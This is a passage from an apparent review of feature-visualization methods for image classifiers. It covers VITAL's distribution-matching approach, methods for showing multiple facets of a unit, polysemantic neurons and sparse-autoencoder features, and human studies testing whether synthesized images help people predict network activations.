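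DeepInversion also can't be used on networks without batch normalisation. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, normally use layer normalisation, which calculates a new mean and variance for every input and stores neither. One could measure the missing statistics by running training photographs through the network, but the same photographs could also provide separate statistics for each class, and more than just a mean and a variance.

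### Matching sorted activations

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, does both. They found that activations don't consistently follow a Gaussian or any other standard distribution, so VITAL matches the measured values themselves. For a class, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose 50 random training photographs of the class as reference images.
2. Run them through the frozen network and record the activations in a few blocks of layers, usually five.
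3. In each channel, sort the activations of each reference image from lowest to highest. Average the 50 sorted lists, so that the lowest values are averaged together, then the second lowest, and so on.
4. Start from a noise image, shift it slightly at random, and run it through the same network.
5. In each channel, pair the image's lowest activation with the lowest value in the averaged list, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on up to the highest.
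6. Calculate the mean squared difference between the pairs, and add small total variation and L2 penalties.
7. Pass the gradient back to the pixels, update the image, and repeat from the random shift.

A transparency map like MACO's then hides the areas that mattered little to the optimisation. For an inner neuron, the references are small patches cut from training photographs. VITAL ranks the patches by how strongly they activate the neuron and keeps the top 50, each from a different photograph.

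To see how the loss works, take a channel with four positions. Suppose it detects eyes, and a generated image has eyes in three places, giving activations of (0.1, 5.0, 4.8, 4.9). The reference has one eye, with activations of (0.0, 0.2, 0.3, 5.0). The generated image's lowest value is in position 1, followed by positions 3, 4 and 2. Assigning the reference values in that order gives the targets (0.0, 5.0, 0.2, 0.3), and the loss is

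$$\frac{0.1^2 + 0^2 + 4.6^2 + 4.6^2}{4} \approx 10.6$$

The gradient leaves the eye in position 2 unchanged and pushes down the activations in positions 3 and 4, so VITAL discourages repeated patterns unless the reference images contain them too. The channel objective from activation maximization would increase those activations, because it maximizes the sum over all positions. It gives the image with three eyes a score of 14.8 and the reference a score of 5.5.

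Matching only the mean and variance would miss some differences that sorting detects. The values (−2.25, 2.45, 2.55, 2.75) have the same mean and variance as the reference, but they contain three moderate responses instead of one strong one. DeepInversion's term would be zero for this channel, while the sorted loss would be about 5.1. Negative values are possible because batch normalisation usually comes before the step that replaces them with zero.

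However, sorting discards position. One layer's loss is the same wherever the eye is, and because VITAL treats each channel separately, that loss doesn't require the eye to be near the ear. Later layers constrain position somewhat, since their neurons receive input from larger areas and can respond to arrangements of parts. When Görgün and colleagues matched one block of ResNet50 at a time, early blocks produced mostly colours and textures. Later blocks added shape and structure, but also more high-frequency noise.

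### Weighting by relevance

An inner neuron's reference patches usually contain things it doesn't respond to. If a neuron responds to animals' ears and most of the animals in its patches stand on grass, other channels will respond to the grass, and matching their activations would put grass in the picture. This is the same bird-on-a-branch problem that makes dataset examples hard to interpret.

For inner neurons, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the target before sorting. It estimates relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts at the target neuron and divides its activation among the neurons that contributed to it. In the simplest version, if an activation of 6 came from inputs that contributed 4 and 2, those inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. The same rule then divides each of these amounts among the neurons one layer further back.

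If grass doesn't contribute to the ear neuron, its relevance is close to zero, and so is the product, however active the grass channel is. Adding grass to the generated image therefore no longer reduces the loss. Irrelevant grass would also give a product of zero, so matching the product doesn't penalise it, but the small penalties favour leaving the area plain. The picture now depends on LRP correctly identifying what contributed to the neuron.

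### Scores on five networks

Görgün and colleagues used each method to make three images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In the table, the number before the slash is the percentage of images that the network under study assigned to the intended class. The number after it is the percentage that CLIP assigned to that class when choosing among text descriptions of all 1,000 classes. The network under study classified all the real photographs correctly, because they were selected that way. Plug-In Inversion is an older method that relies on random changes to the image instead of stored statistics.

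| Method | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | ConvNeXt | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – / 69.11 | – / 70.64 | – / 65.66 | – / 64.78 | – / 65.83 |
| VITAL | 99.90 / 66.62 | 99.93 / 58.70 | 99.97 / 63.53 | 99.80 / 68.17 | 89.60 / 55.97 |
| DeepInversion | 100 / 29.90 | 100 / 10.00 | – | – | – |
| Plug-In Inversion | 100 / 17.53 | 100 / 11.00 | 100 / 1.97 | 100 / 15.70 | 100 / 38.47 |
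| MACO | 29.43 / 12.87 | 9.20 / 9.33 | 66.07 / 7.20 | 44.33 / 3.93 | 24.87 / 17.53 |
| Fourier | 21.30 / 6.73 | 15.53 / 4.87 | 60.07 / 2.77 | 25.30 / 1.67 | 17.03 / 10.30 |

CLIP recognises VITAL's images far more often than any other method's, on every network. VITAL's results are most impressive on the two vision transformers (ViT), where DeepInversion doesn't work and MACO does badly. On ViT-L-16, CLIP recognises VITAL's images slightly more often than real photographs, perhaps because an image based on 50 references is more typical of its class than many single photographs. VITAL takes about 40 seconds per class image, including processing the references, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO and one to three minutes for DeepInversion. VITAL takes two to three minutes for an inner neuron.

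The gap between VITAL and the older methods may be smaller than the table suggests. Fel and colleagues reported that other classifiers recognised 64% to 91% of MACO's images, though for different networks, so ResNet50's figure of only 29.43% for the images made for it is surprising. Görgün and colleagues blame irrelevant features in the images. For example, ResNet50 gave MACO's image of a Maltese dog a 41% probability of being a silky terrier and a 20% probability of being a coral reef. The settings clearly matter too, because MACO's figure on ResNet50 fell to 2.10% when the resolution was 1,024 pixels instead of 224, although Görgün and colleagues found the larger images easier to read.

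DeepInversion's 29.90% is also far below the 80% to 94% that Yin and colleagues measured with other classifiers. Those classifiers were all trained on ImageNet, like the network under study, whereas CLIP was trained on other data. Yin and colleagues also used batches of 1,216 images instead of 64.

### What the scores can show

VITAL also gets much better FID scores than MACO, but Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is "aligned with our objective", since VITAL matches feature distributions directly. The overlap is greatest when FID uses features from the network under study, as in the paper's main results. VITAL still scores better with features from another network, ResNet50, but its lead is much smaller. On ConvNeXt, VITAL's FID is 3.92 and MACO's is 62.55 with the network's own features, about 16 times as high. With ResNet50 features, the supplement gives 88.63 for VITAL and 369.64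 for MACO, about four times as high. On ViT-L-32, the same change reduces the ratio from about 16 to 1.6.

The near-perfect accuracy on ResNet50 is an almost automatic result of the method. ResNet50 averages each channel of its last block over all positions and calculates the class scores as weighted sums of these averages, plus constants. If VITAL matches the sorted values exactly, it also matches the averages, so the image's score for each class equals the mean score of the 50 reference images. When those are photographs of tigers, "tiger" will almost certainly have the highest mean score. The network's confidence supports this explanation. It gave "tiger" a probability of 0.861 for VITAL's image and 0.863 for real tigers, but 0.998 for DeepInversion's image, which directly optimises the class output.

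This is an advantage if the aim is to avoid exaggerated images. However, the 99.90% figure is mainly evidence that the optimisation worked, rather than evidence about the network.

CLIP gives a fairer test, because it plays no part in making the images. But it only measures whether the class is recognisable, and VITAL begins with 50 photographs of that class. A method that just returned one of those photographs that ResNet50 classifies correctly would score 100% on the network's own accuracy and about 69% with CLIP. A collection of such photographs would also have an excellent FID. The method would beat VITAL on all three measures, but we would learn no more about the network from it than from a dataset example.

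### What the reference images put into the picture

When VITAL visualizes a class, the loss that produced these scores doesn't include the class output. It matches activations in earlier layers, and the choice of class affects it only through the labels on the reference photographs. If someone scrambled the weights of ResNet50's final layer, VITAL would still produce the same picture of a tiger, although the network would probably no longer classify it as one. The picture depends on what the earlier layers encode, which includes many things that the class output may ignore. This is especially true of the first block, which still contains most of the colour and texture.

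An experiment with the wrong references shows how closely the picture follows them. Görgün and colleagues mixed photographs from outside the class into the reference set and tested the results on ResNet50:

| Photographs from outside the class | Network's own accuracy | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.90 | 66.62 |
| 5 | 99.97 | 61.03 |
| 10 | 99.83 | 56.20 |
| 20 | 99.93 | 47.30 |

The images became steadily harder for CLIP to recognise, while the network's accuracy hardly changed. Averaging probably explains this as well, since a minority of stray photographs won't stop the intended class from having the highest mean score. The network can therefore assign a picture to the intended class even when much of its content comes from photographs of something else. The references needn't come from the training set. When they were held-out photographs of the right class, CLIP recognised 61.63% of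 the images.

The authors rightly try to remove irrelevant content, mainly through relevance weighting. For the class "agaric", a type of mushroom, the picture showed the whole mushroom without the weighting, but only the cap and its colouring with it. If LRP is accurate, ResNet50 largely ignores the stem, and the clearer, unweighted picture shows something the class output doesn't use.

Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between making the image easy for people to interpret and keeping it faithful to the model's reasoning. Their main class results use the version without relevance weighting, so the high CLIP scores are for the more readable images and don't measure how recognisable the more faithful ones would be.

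For inner neurons, where VITAL does use the weighting, the evidence is more direct. Görgün and colleagues compared synthesised images for 90 neurons with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. They measured the probability that a random synthesised image activates the neuron more than a random one of these photographs, which would be about 0.5 for a perfect match. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO, so VITAL's images activate the neurons about as much as their strongest real inputs do. This tests the target neuron itself, but not whether everything in the picture contributes to the activation.

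### Averages and failures

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* groups VITAL with activation maximization and criticises them all for a "typical set mismatch", meaning that the highest point of a distribution can look very different from an ordinary sample. For example, if every value in a 224-by-224 colour image is independent Gaussian noise, the most probable image is a uniform grey, but practically no sample looks like it. The criticism only partly fits VITAL, because VITAL doesn't look for the highest activation. The paper's experiments don't include VITAL, so they don't show how serious the problem is for VITAL in practice.

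But averaging the references can cause a similar mismatch. Suppose a stripe channel has activations of (0, 5, 5, 5) for a close-up of a tiger and (0, 0, 0, 5) for a distant one. The averaged target is (0, 2.5, 2.5, 5), which includes half-strength stripes that appear in neither photograph. In line with this, Görgün and colleagues found that increasing the number of references from 5 to 50 worsened the FID on ResNet50 from 40.30 to 58.79, even though CLIP's recognition rate rose from 57.60% to 66.62%. More references seem to make the images easier to recognise but less like the variety of real photographs.

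The paper also reports cases where VITAL fails. Its images of vacuum cleaners and ambulances on ResNet50 are hard to interpret, which Görgün and colleagues attribute to the complexity of the scenes. Matching distributions also loses local detail, so the images of a Persian cat on ResNet50 and a husky on ViT-L-32 have unrealistic structure. On ViT-L-32, the images for "scorpion" and "water snake" don't clearly show the animals. In a conference presentation, Görgün and colleagues added that the images sometimes lack spatial coherence, particularly for objects that bend or change shape, as one would expect from a loss that ignores position. Participants in their user studies generally preferred VITAL to the older methods, but were less confident about its images of ResNet50's inner neurons.

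Comparisons between networks need extra care because the authors set each block's weight separately for each network. The final block has a weight of 100 for DenseNet121, 1 for ResNet50 and 0.1 for ViT-L-32. Early blocks mainly supply colour and texture and later ones supply shape, so a difference between two networks' pictures of a husky could come from these weights rather than from what the networks have learned.

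## Can one picture show everything a unit responds to?

Activation maximization returns one image that activates a unit close to its maximum. But a unit may respond to several quite different kinds of input, called facets, and to weaker versions of each. Nguyen and colleagues mention a unit in CaffeNet that responds to both human faces and lion faces. A synthesised human face would correctly show one facet of this unit, but someone who saw only that image would not expect the unit to respond to lions.

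Starting again from different noise rarely reveals a unit's other facets. Nguyen and colleagues report that different starts often lead to similar images, as they did in Erhan and colleagues' early experiments. This is probably because noise contains no trace of any facet, so the early gradients are similar and the optimization produces the facet that is easiest to build up each time.

Dataset examples can show more variety, but the top nine may not be enough. For example, if a unit's activation reaches 10 for human faces but only 8 for lion faces, and at least nine photographs of people activate it above 8, the top nine will contain no lions.

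### Clusters of real images

An early attempt to show several facets came from Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*. They studied class outputs, and noticed that an ordinary class image is a composite, with parts of the object in different styles scattered all over it. The way a classifier calculates its scores helps to explain this. The score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the activations $h_k$ in the last hidden layer, plus a constant:

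$$S_c = \sum_k w_{ck} h_k + b_c$$

Suppose whole oranges activate some of the neurons that feed a classifier's "orange" score, and orange slices activate others. If both groups have positive weights, the image that maximizes the score will contain both whole oranges and slices. If two sets of activations each score "orange" above every other class, any average of them does too, because each class's score for the average is the average of its scores for the two sets.

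To separate the styles, Wei and colleagues restricted which neurons could contribute:

1. Run photographs of the class through the network and record the activations in the last hidden layer.
2. Group similar sets of activations into clusters.
3. For each cluster, make a mask with $m_k = 1$ for neurons that are active and $m_k = 0$ for the rest.
4. Optimise an image for the class score, but let the gradient pass only through the active neurons:

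$$\sum_k m_k w_{ck} \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x}$$

The resulting images for a class differed in scale, angle, colour, condition or content. *Feature Visualization* summarises the method as optimising for the centres of the clusters, but the 2015 paper describes masks. The method still optimises the image for the class score, and the cluster only determines which neurons can raise that score.

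Wei and colleagues also tried masks that switched off a random half of the neurons in the hidden fully connected layers. Different masks produced different poses, species and layouts, while changing the random start made less difference. So changing the objective seems to be an easier way to get variety than changing the random start. In another experiment, they allowed only part of the last convolutional layer's 6-by-6 grid to contribute. "Terrier" produced dog heads at every position, but "monastery" produced domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom.

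The evidence for the class images consists of selected pictures, and some of what they show comes from photographs. Wei and colleagues found that images with very different colours could produce activations within 1% of each other in the last convolutional layer. They therefore added a penalty that pulls small patches of the image towards patches from real photographs of the class. The penalty makes the colours more natural, but it also makes them weak evidence about the network.

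In 2016, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced multifaceted feature visualization, which uses clusters differently. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it in their survey, the method groups the training images, averages each group, and starts the optimisation from each average instead of from noise, without changing the objective. An average of many photographs is too blurred to show an object clearly, but it has a rough layout and colour scheme that gradient ascent tends to build on.

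Optimization also tends to leave in place whatever doesn't affect the activation. If most photographs in a group have a blue sky, their average will have a blue area at the top, and the finished picture may keep it even if the unit ignores sky. *Feature Visualization* says that this approach had limited success.

Both methods can only find facets that are present in the data. If the dataset has no lion faces, no cluster will represent them, even if the unit would respond strongly to one. *Feature Visualization* says that dataset-based methods can separate facets more naturally than its own method, but may be less helpful for understanding what a model will do on different data.

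### Pushing the images apart

The method in *Feature Visualization* needs no photographs. It optimises several images at once and adds a diversity term that rewards them for being different from each other. The comparison uses Gram matrices, which come from style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the style of another. For an image $a$, the entry for channels $i$ and $j$ of a chosen layer is

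$$G^{(a)}_{ij} = \sum_{p} A^{(a)}_{p,i}\, A^{(a)}_{p,j}$$

where $A^{(a)}_{p,i}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$. The entry is large when both channels are active at the same places. The diversity term is the negative cosine similarity between these matrices, added up over all pairs of images:

$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G^{(a)}) \cdot \mathrm{vec}(G^{(b)})}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G^{(a)}) \rVert \, \lVert \mathrm{vec}(G^{(b)}) \rVert}$$

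Here $\mathrm{vec}$ flattens a matrix into one long list. The optimiser maximises the total activation plus $\mu C$, where $\mu$ sets the weight given to diversity.

For example, suppose a layer has three positions and two channels, one for fur and one for eyes. Two images that both have fur activations of (2, 2, 2) and no eyes have identical Gram matrices, so their cosine similarity is 1 and $C = -2$. If an eye replaces the fur at the last position of one image, that image's fur activations become (2, 2, 0) and its eye activations (0, 0, 3). The similarity falls to about 0.66 and $C$ rises to −1.33. Swapping the eye with the fur at another position would not change $C$, because the sum over positions discards location. The term therefore encourages different textures and parts more than different arrangements.

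*Feature Visualization* applied the diversity term to several channels of GoogLeNet. An ordinary visualization of one channel, unit 143 in layer mixed4a, shows two eyes and edges that only curve downwards, which suggests the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards. The channel therefore seems to respond mostly to fur texture. Dataset examples broadly confirm this and include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

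For a channel in a later layer (mixed5a, unit 9), the diverse images show several types of ball, which look different but have an obvious common meaning. The images for a third channel (mixed4e, unit 55) show cats, foxes and car bodies, which have no obvious common meaning.

The diversity term can also add things unrelated to the unit, and *Feature Visualization* gives eyes as an example. In the calculation above, if the unit responds only to fur, replacing a patch of fur with an eye lowers the activation by 2 but raises $C$ by 0.67, so the optimiser will add the eye whenever $\mu$ is above about 3. A feature's absence from a diverse image can therefore be more informative than its presence. A high activation without eyes shows that the unit can respond strongly without them, but eyes in one of the images may be there only because the others have none.

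The facets may also differ from the ones a person would choose. In the ball example, a person might want footballs clearly separated from golf balls and tennis balls, but the term only rewards images for differing. Nguyen and colleagues ask more generally how different two images should be, and by what measure. They also list an alternative that avoids this choice by activating two units together. Maximising "bird" with "apron", and then "bird" with "candles", gives two distinct pictures of birds, though the researcher has to decide what kind of variety to look for.

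These methods all push the activation up, so they don't show moderate responses and can miss much of what a unit responds to. Thompson and colleagues' language-model neuron for phrases like "for example" also responded weakly to many unrelated things. Generating more maximising images doesn't solve this, because a function's extremes don't determine its values elsewhere. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, instead showed each synthesised image alongside photographs drawn at random from ten equal intervals between zero and the highest activation observed.

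### Units with unrelated meanings

Researchers call a unit like the one for cats, foxes and cars polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, gives a stricter definition for neurons, which requires that two distinct concepts both activate the neuron strongly and that changing those activations affects the model's behaviour for both. Feature visualization can provide evidence for the first condition but not the second.

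For a polysemantic unit, a perfect set of diverse images would still be a list of unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network, and considered directions instead. A small example shows why a direction can be clearer. Suppose that cats activate neurons 1 and 2, cars activate neurons 1 and 3, and balls activate neurons 2 and 3, always with a strength of 1. Every neuron then responds to two unrelated things. But the combination

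$$\tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3)$$

is 1 for a cat and 0 for a car or a ball.

A network that stores more concepts than it has neurons can't separate them exactly, so each direction will respond slightly to other concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks do store this many concepts, which would explain why so many neurons are mixed.

Random directions in a network's activation space tend to be less interpretable than individual neurons. *Network Dissection* (2017) applied random rotations to the activations of 256 channels in a place classifier, then counted how many visual concepts the resulting units matched. The count fell as the rotations grew larger. *Feature Visualization* likewise found that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons. A better set of directions therefore has to be learned from the network's activations.

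Sparse autoencoders are now a common way to do this. They approximate a layer's activations as

$$h(x) \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction, and $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$. One can then maximise a single $f_i(x)$, as *SALVE* did for its golf-ball feature.

### Are learned directions easier to visualize?

Gorton's work is the most direct comparison with the 2017 pictures, because it applies sparse autoencoders to the same network and makes images in much the same way. One neuron responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder seems to split it into a general boundary detector and one specifically for fur. Another neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations, and it mostly splits into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. When Gorton strengthened the penalty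 that keeps features sparse, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose, which suggests that the double-curve feature was a flaw in the autoencoder. These are well-chosen cases from early layers, and Gorton presents them as examples rather than a systematic test.

Broader comparisons use photographs. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, scored a direction by how similar its five most activating images were. In an early layer of a classifier for small images, learned directions scored higher than neurons. Simple clustering of the activations did better than a sparse autoencoder, so the benefit doesn't depend on the more elaborate method.

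Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested 481 people on two convolutional networks. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated either a neuron or a learned direction, then picked which of two new photographs matched them. They did better with directions, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The directions came from non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates activations as sums of patterns without negative values. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues learned ten directions from the 300 photographs that activated it most, and tested the one that was most often the strongest. In effect, the study compared each neuron with one of its most common facets, so it makes sense that the facet was easier to recognise.

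There is less evidence about synthesised images, and it is more mixed. In TEXTER, Yamauchi and colleagues switched from neurons to sparse-autoencoder features, which helped with a vision transformer but not with a ResNet-50. Their test measured the network's response, not whether people understood the picture.

A study with people also shows large differences between networks. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed participants a MACO image of a sparse-autoencoder feature, nine photographs that activated it, and heatmaps of where it was active. Participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance, the typical score was 86 for an ordinary supervised transformer and 71 for DINOv2, a widely used model trained without labels. In other trials, people described features in words. They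 were most confident about DINOv2's features, but their descriptions of those features agreed with each other least. The study didn't compare features with neurons, and because participants always saw all three kinds of evidence together, it can't show how much the MACO image helped.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, are more doubtful about the features. They trained autoencoders in 27 combinations of design, vision model and dataset. A language model described each feature using captions of image patches, then used the description to predict the feature's activation on other patches. The average correlation between predicted and real activations never exceeded 0.44, and standard measures of interpretability mostly disagreed with this score and with each other. The captions lose visual detail, which may partly explain these results.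 The study didn't score neurons for comparison, and they call the wider evidence on whether sparse-autoencoder features are more interpretable than neurons inconclusive.

*DUNE* (2026) keeps the original unit but divides it into subunits. It records how much each unit in the previous layer contributes to the chosen unit on many images, clusters these contributions, and builds a subunit for each cluster. One subunit might respond to cats through their ears and whiskers, and another to cars through their wheels and windows. The subunits add up exactly to the original unit, whereas a sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations. A researcher could make a separate image for each subunit, but as with the methods from 2015 and 2016, the clusters can only reflect what is in the image collection.

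## Do the pictures help people predict what a network will do?

A picture of a unit can look clear and still give people the wrong idea of what the unit does. To find out whether people have learned anything from such pictures, researchers ask them to predict how the unit will respond to new images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the usefulness of an explanation as

$$U = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

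The second term is important because people can answer some questions about a network using common sense alone. People who saw no pictures have scored from about 50% to 83%, depending on how the researchers chose the questions.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed a test that several later studies have adapted. It uses channels of GoogLeNet and works like this:

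1. The participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it as little as possible. Either all of them come from the 2017 recipe in *Feature Visualization*, or all of them are ImageNet photographs.
2. Two new photographs appear, one with a very high activation and one with a very low activation.
3. The participant chooses the one that they think activates the channel more, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.

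In an experiment with ten participants, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, participants scored 82 ± 4% with synthetic reference images and 92 ± 2% with photographs (the ranges are two standard errors). Without any references, accuracy was close to chance. The synthetic images therefore helped a lot, but the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had intended only as a baseline, helped more. If we assume that people either know the answer or guess, they knew it in 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

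A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 65 ± 5% for synthetic images and 73 ± 4% for photographs. With nine images, it was 72 ± 4% and 91 ± 3%, respectively. The extra images helped more when they were photographs, probably because photographs have varied backgrounds, which make it easier to see what the images have in common.

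Some participants were experts, meaning they knew about feature visualization or at least convolutional networks. They did no better than lay people (p = 0.44), and both groups did better with photographs. Borowski and colleagues also tested channels that *Feature Visualization* had singled out as easy to interpret, because published examples might be unusually good. Accuracy was slightly higher on these than on random channels, but the difference wasn't significant for either synthetic images (p = 0.18) or photographs (p = 0.59). With so few participants, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect of expertise or channel selection. They are much better evidence for the large difference between synthetic images and photographs.

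People disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few found them exhausting to understand. Four participants said their first gut feeling was more reliable than thinking about it. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that people had chosen correctly and didn't know how they had done it. High accuracy in this test therefore doesn't mean someone could say what the channel detects.

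One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the questions are also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mostly needed for natural inputs, and that optimised images should help there too if they show more precisely what a unit responds to. This is a good answer for anyone who wants to predict a network's response to ordinary photographs.

But the test can't detect the main advantage that *Feature Visualization* claims for optimisation, that it separates causes from correlates. If a channel responds to branches that usually have birds on them, the strongly activating photograph will probably show both, and the other might show a teapot. Someone who wrongly believes that the channel detects birds will still choose correctly. A synthetic image that showed only the branch would explain the channel better but wouldn't improve the score.

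### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, came closer to testing whether people can tell which part of a photograph activates a channel, such as the bird rather than the branch. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a uniform colour. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more, so it helped to know which part of the photograph mattered.

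The study had 323 crowdsourced participants and over 12,000 trials. For each type of reference image, the main results come from 50 people who passed the quality checks. Zimmermann and colleagues also calculated how well simple rules would do without any knowledge of the channel:

| Reference images or rule | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67 ± 4 |
| Nine photographs | 66 to 67 |
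| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 66 to 67 |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66 to 67 |
| No reference images | 60 ± 3 |
| Rule: choose the copy that hides less of the main object | 63 ± 1 |
| Rule: choose the copy whose hidden area has less contrast | 63 |

Participants predicted significantly better with any type of reference image than with none, but no type was significantly better than another. Accuracy with synthetic images was about seven points higher than with no images, and only four points higher than with the best simple rules. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

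These results provide no evidence that synthetic images show causes better than photographs do, but they don't rule out a small advantage, since the margins of error are several points wide. The test is also quite coarse. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, the square hides about 16% of the area, so it may well cover a bird's feet and the branch together. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size limits how precisely it can cover the important part. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two copies had very different activations, so some questions were hard regardless of the references.

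The photographs' ten-point lead in the earlier test disappeared in this one. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated part of the earlier test on the same online platform and photographs again did better, so using online participants doesn't explain the change. The lead may have disappeared because both copies come from the same photograph, so a general resemblance to the reference photographs no longer helps participants choose between them. If so, some of the lead in the earlier test came from matching similar scenes rather than from understanding the channel.

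Participants agreed with each other only moderately, with scores of at most 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Those who saw synthetic images were relatively inconsistent. Accuracy also varied a lot between channels. One of the easier channels seemed to respond to a combination of yellow and black, which was plainly visible in both the reference images and the test photographs.

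### Nine networks

Both of these studies used GoogLeNet, the network for which the 2017 recipe was developed. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, applied the two-photograph test to nine networks:

- GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201, which are convolutional networks of different widths and depths
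- ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer ViT-B
- versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained on 400 million images with text, using the CLIP method
- an adversarially trained ResNet-50

More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. To make the comparison fairer, Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of optimisation steps and the strength of the diversity term so that the synthetic images activated their units to a similar degree.

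Neither larger networks nor larger training datasets helped people make better predictions, although training on more images tends to make a network's decisions more like a person's. The researchers had expected that larger networks might be easier to interpret, because they have more units and may not need to combine several features in one. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for all the networks, and it was lower for ConvNeXt and ViT than for GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the study. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for every network.

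With synthetic images, people's predictions tended to be worse for networks that classified ImageNet more accurately, but there was no such trend with photographs. This suggests that the problem lies in the synthetic images, and that the units of more accurate networks aren't generally harder to understand. Fel and colleagues found that the 2017 recipe gives a vision transformer's images far too much fine detail, which supports this explanation.

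Synthetic images from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 were significantly more helpful than those from the ordinary ResNet-50, and more helpful than those from every other network except GoogLeNet. So changing how a network is trained can make its pictures more informative as well as better looking. But photographs were far more helpful, even for this network.

The scores of around 80% are for the easiest version of the test, in which the two photographs have the most extreme activations in ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues report that performance "breaks down dramatically" when the activations are less extreme. Someone who can tell a channel's most activating photograph from its least activating one may therefore be unable to predict its response to two typical photographs.

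Tests like this are expensive, and a network can have many thousands of units. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore introduces an automatic score for how interpretable a unit is. The score correlates well with the existing human results and, according to the project's page of visualizations, ranks the networks from the 2023 study in the same order as people's answers did. A workshop version of the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports that a further experiment with people confirmed the score's predictions. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes other automatic measures, such as how easy it is to see the common theme in a unit's example images, and compares them with people's judgements.

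Automatic scores make it practical to compare whole networks. However, a score that matches human judgments of familiar kinds of images may not match human judgments of images generated by a new method, so new methods still need to be tested with people.

### MACO and the effect of seeing nothing

Fel and colleagues used the covering test to evaluate MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency in the image and optimises only the phases. They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who did significantly worse than chance, leaving 174. Each person saw images from the 2017 Fourier recipe, MACO images with a transparency map, MACO images without one, or no images. Each person answered 57 questions, covering 19 ImageNet classes on VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT).

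In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the squares as in the 2021 study. The square meant to have little effect often landed on the background. This made the answer obvious, and people who saw no images were right 83% of the time. For the main study, they moved this square to another object in the photograph or to a different part of the same object.

They report the results as differences in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. Raising $e$ to the power of the difference gives the factor by which the odds of a correct answer increase:

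| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| MACO without transparency map, against no images | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| MACO with transparency map, against no images | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| MACO without transparency map, against Fourier | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| MACO with transparency map, against Fourier | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| ResNet50 against ViT | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| VGG16 against ViT | 0.35 | 1.4 |

All these differences are statistically significant. If people were right 60% of the time without images (odds of 1.5 to 1), multiplying their odds by 2.5 would raise their accuracy to 79% (3.75 to 1). This is a substantial benefit, and better evidence for MACO than its automatic scores.

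The transparency map didn't help. People did slightly better without it, though the difference wasn't significant.

The Fourier images weren't significantly better than no images, and Fel and colleagues conclude that the older method doesn't help people understand deeper models. But the figures in the table imply a difference of 0.26 in favour of the Fourier images. In the 2021 study, the improvement from 60% to 67% corresponds to about 0.30. So the two studies found roughly the same small benefit, and they differ mainly in whether it was statistically significant.

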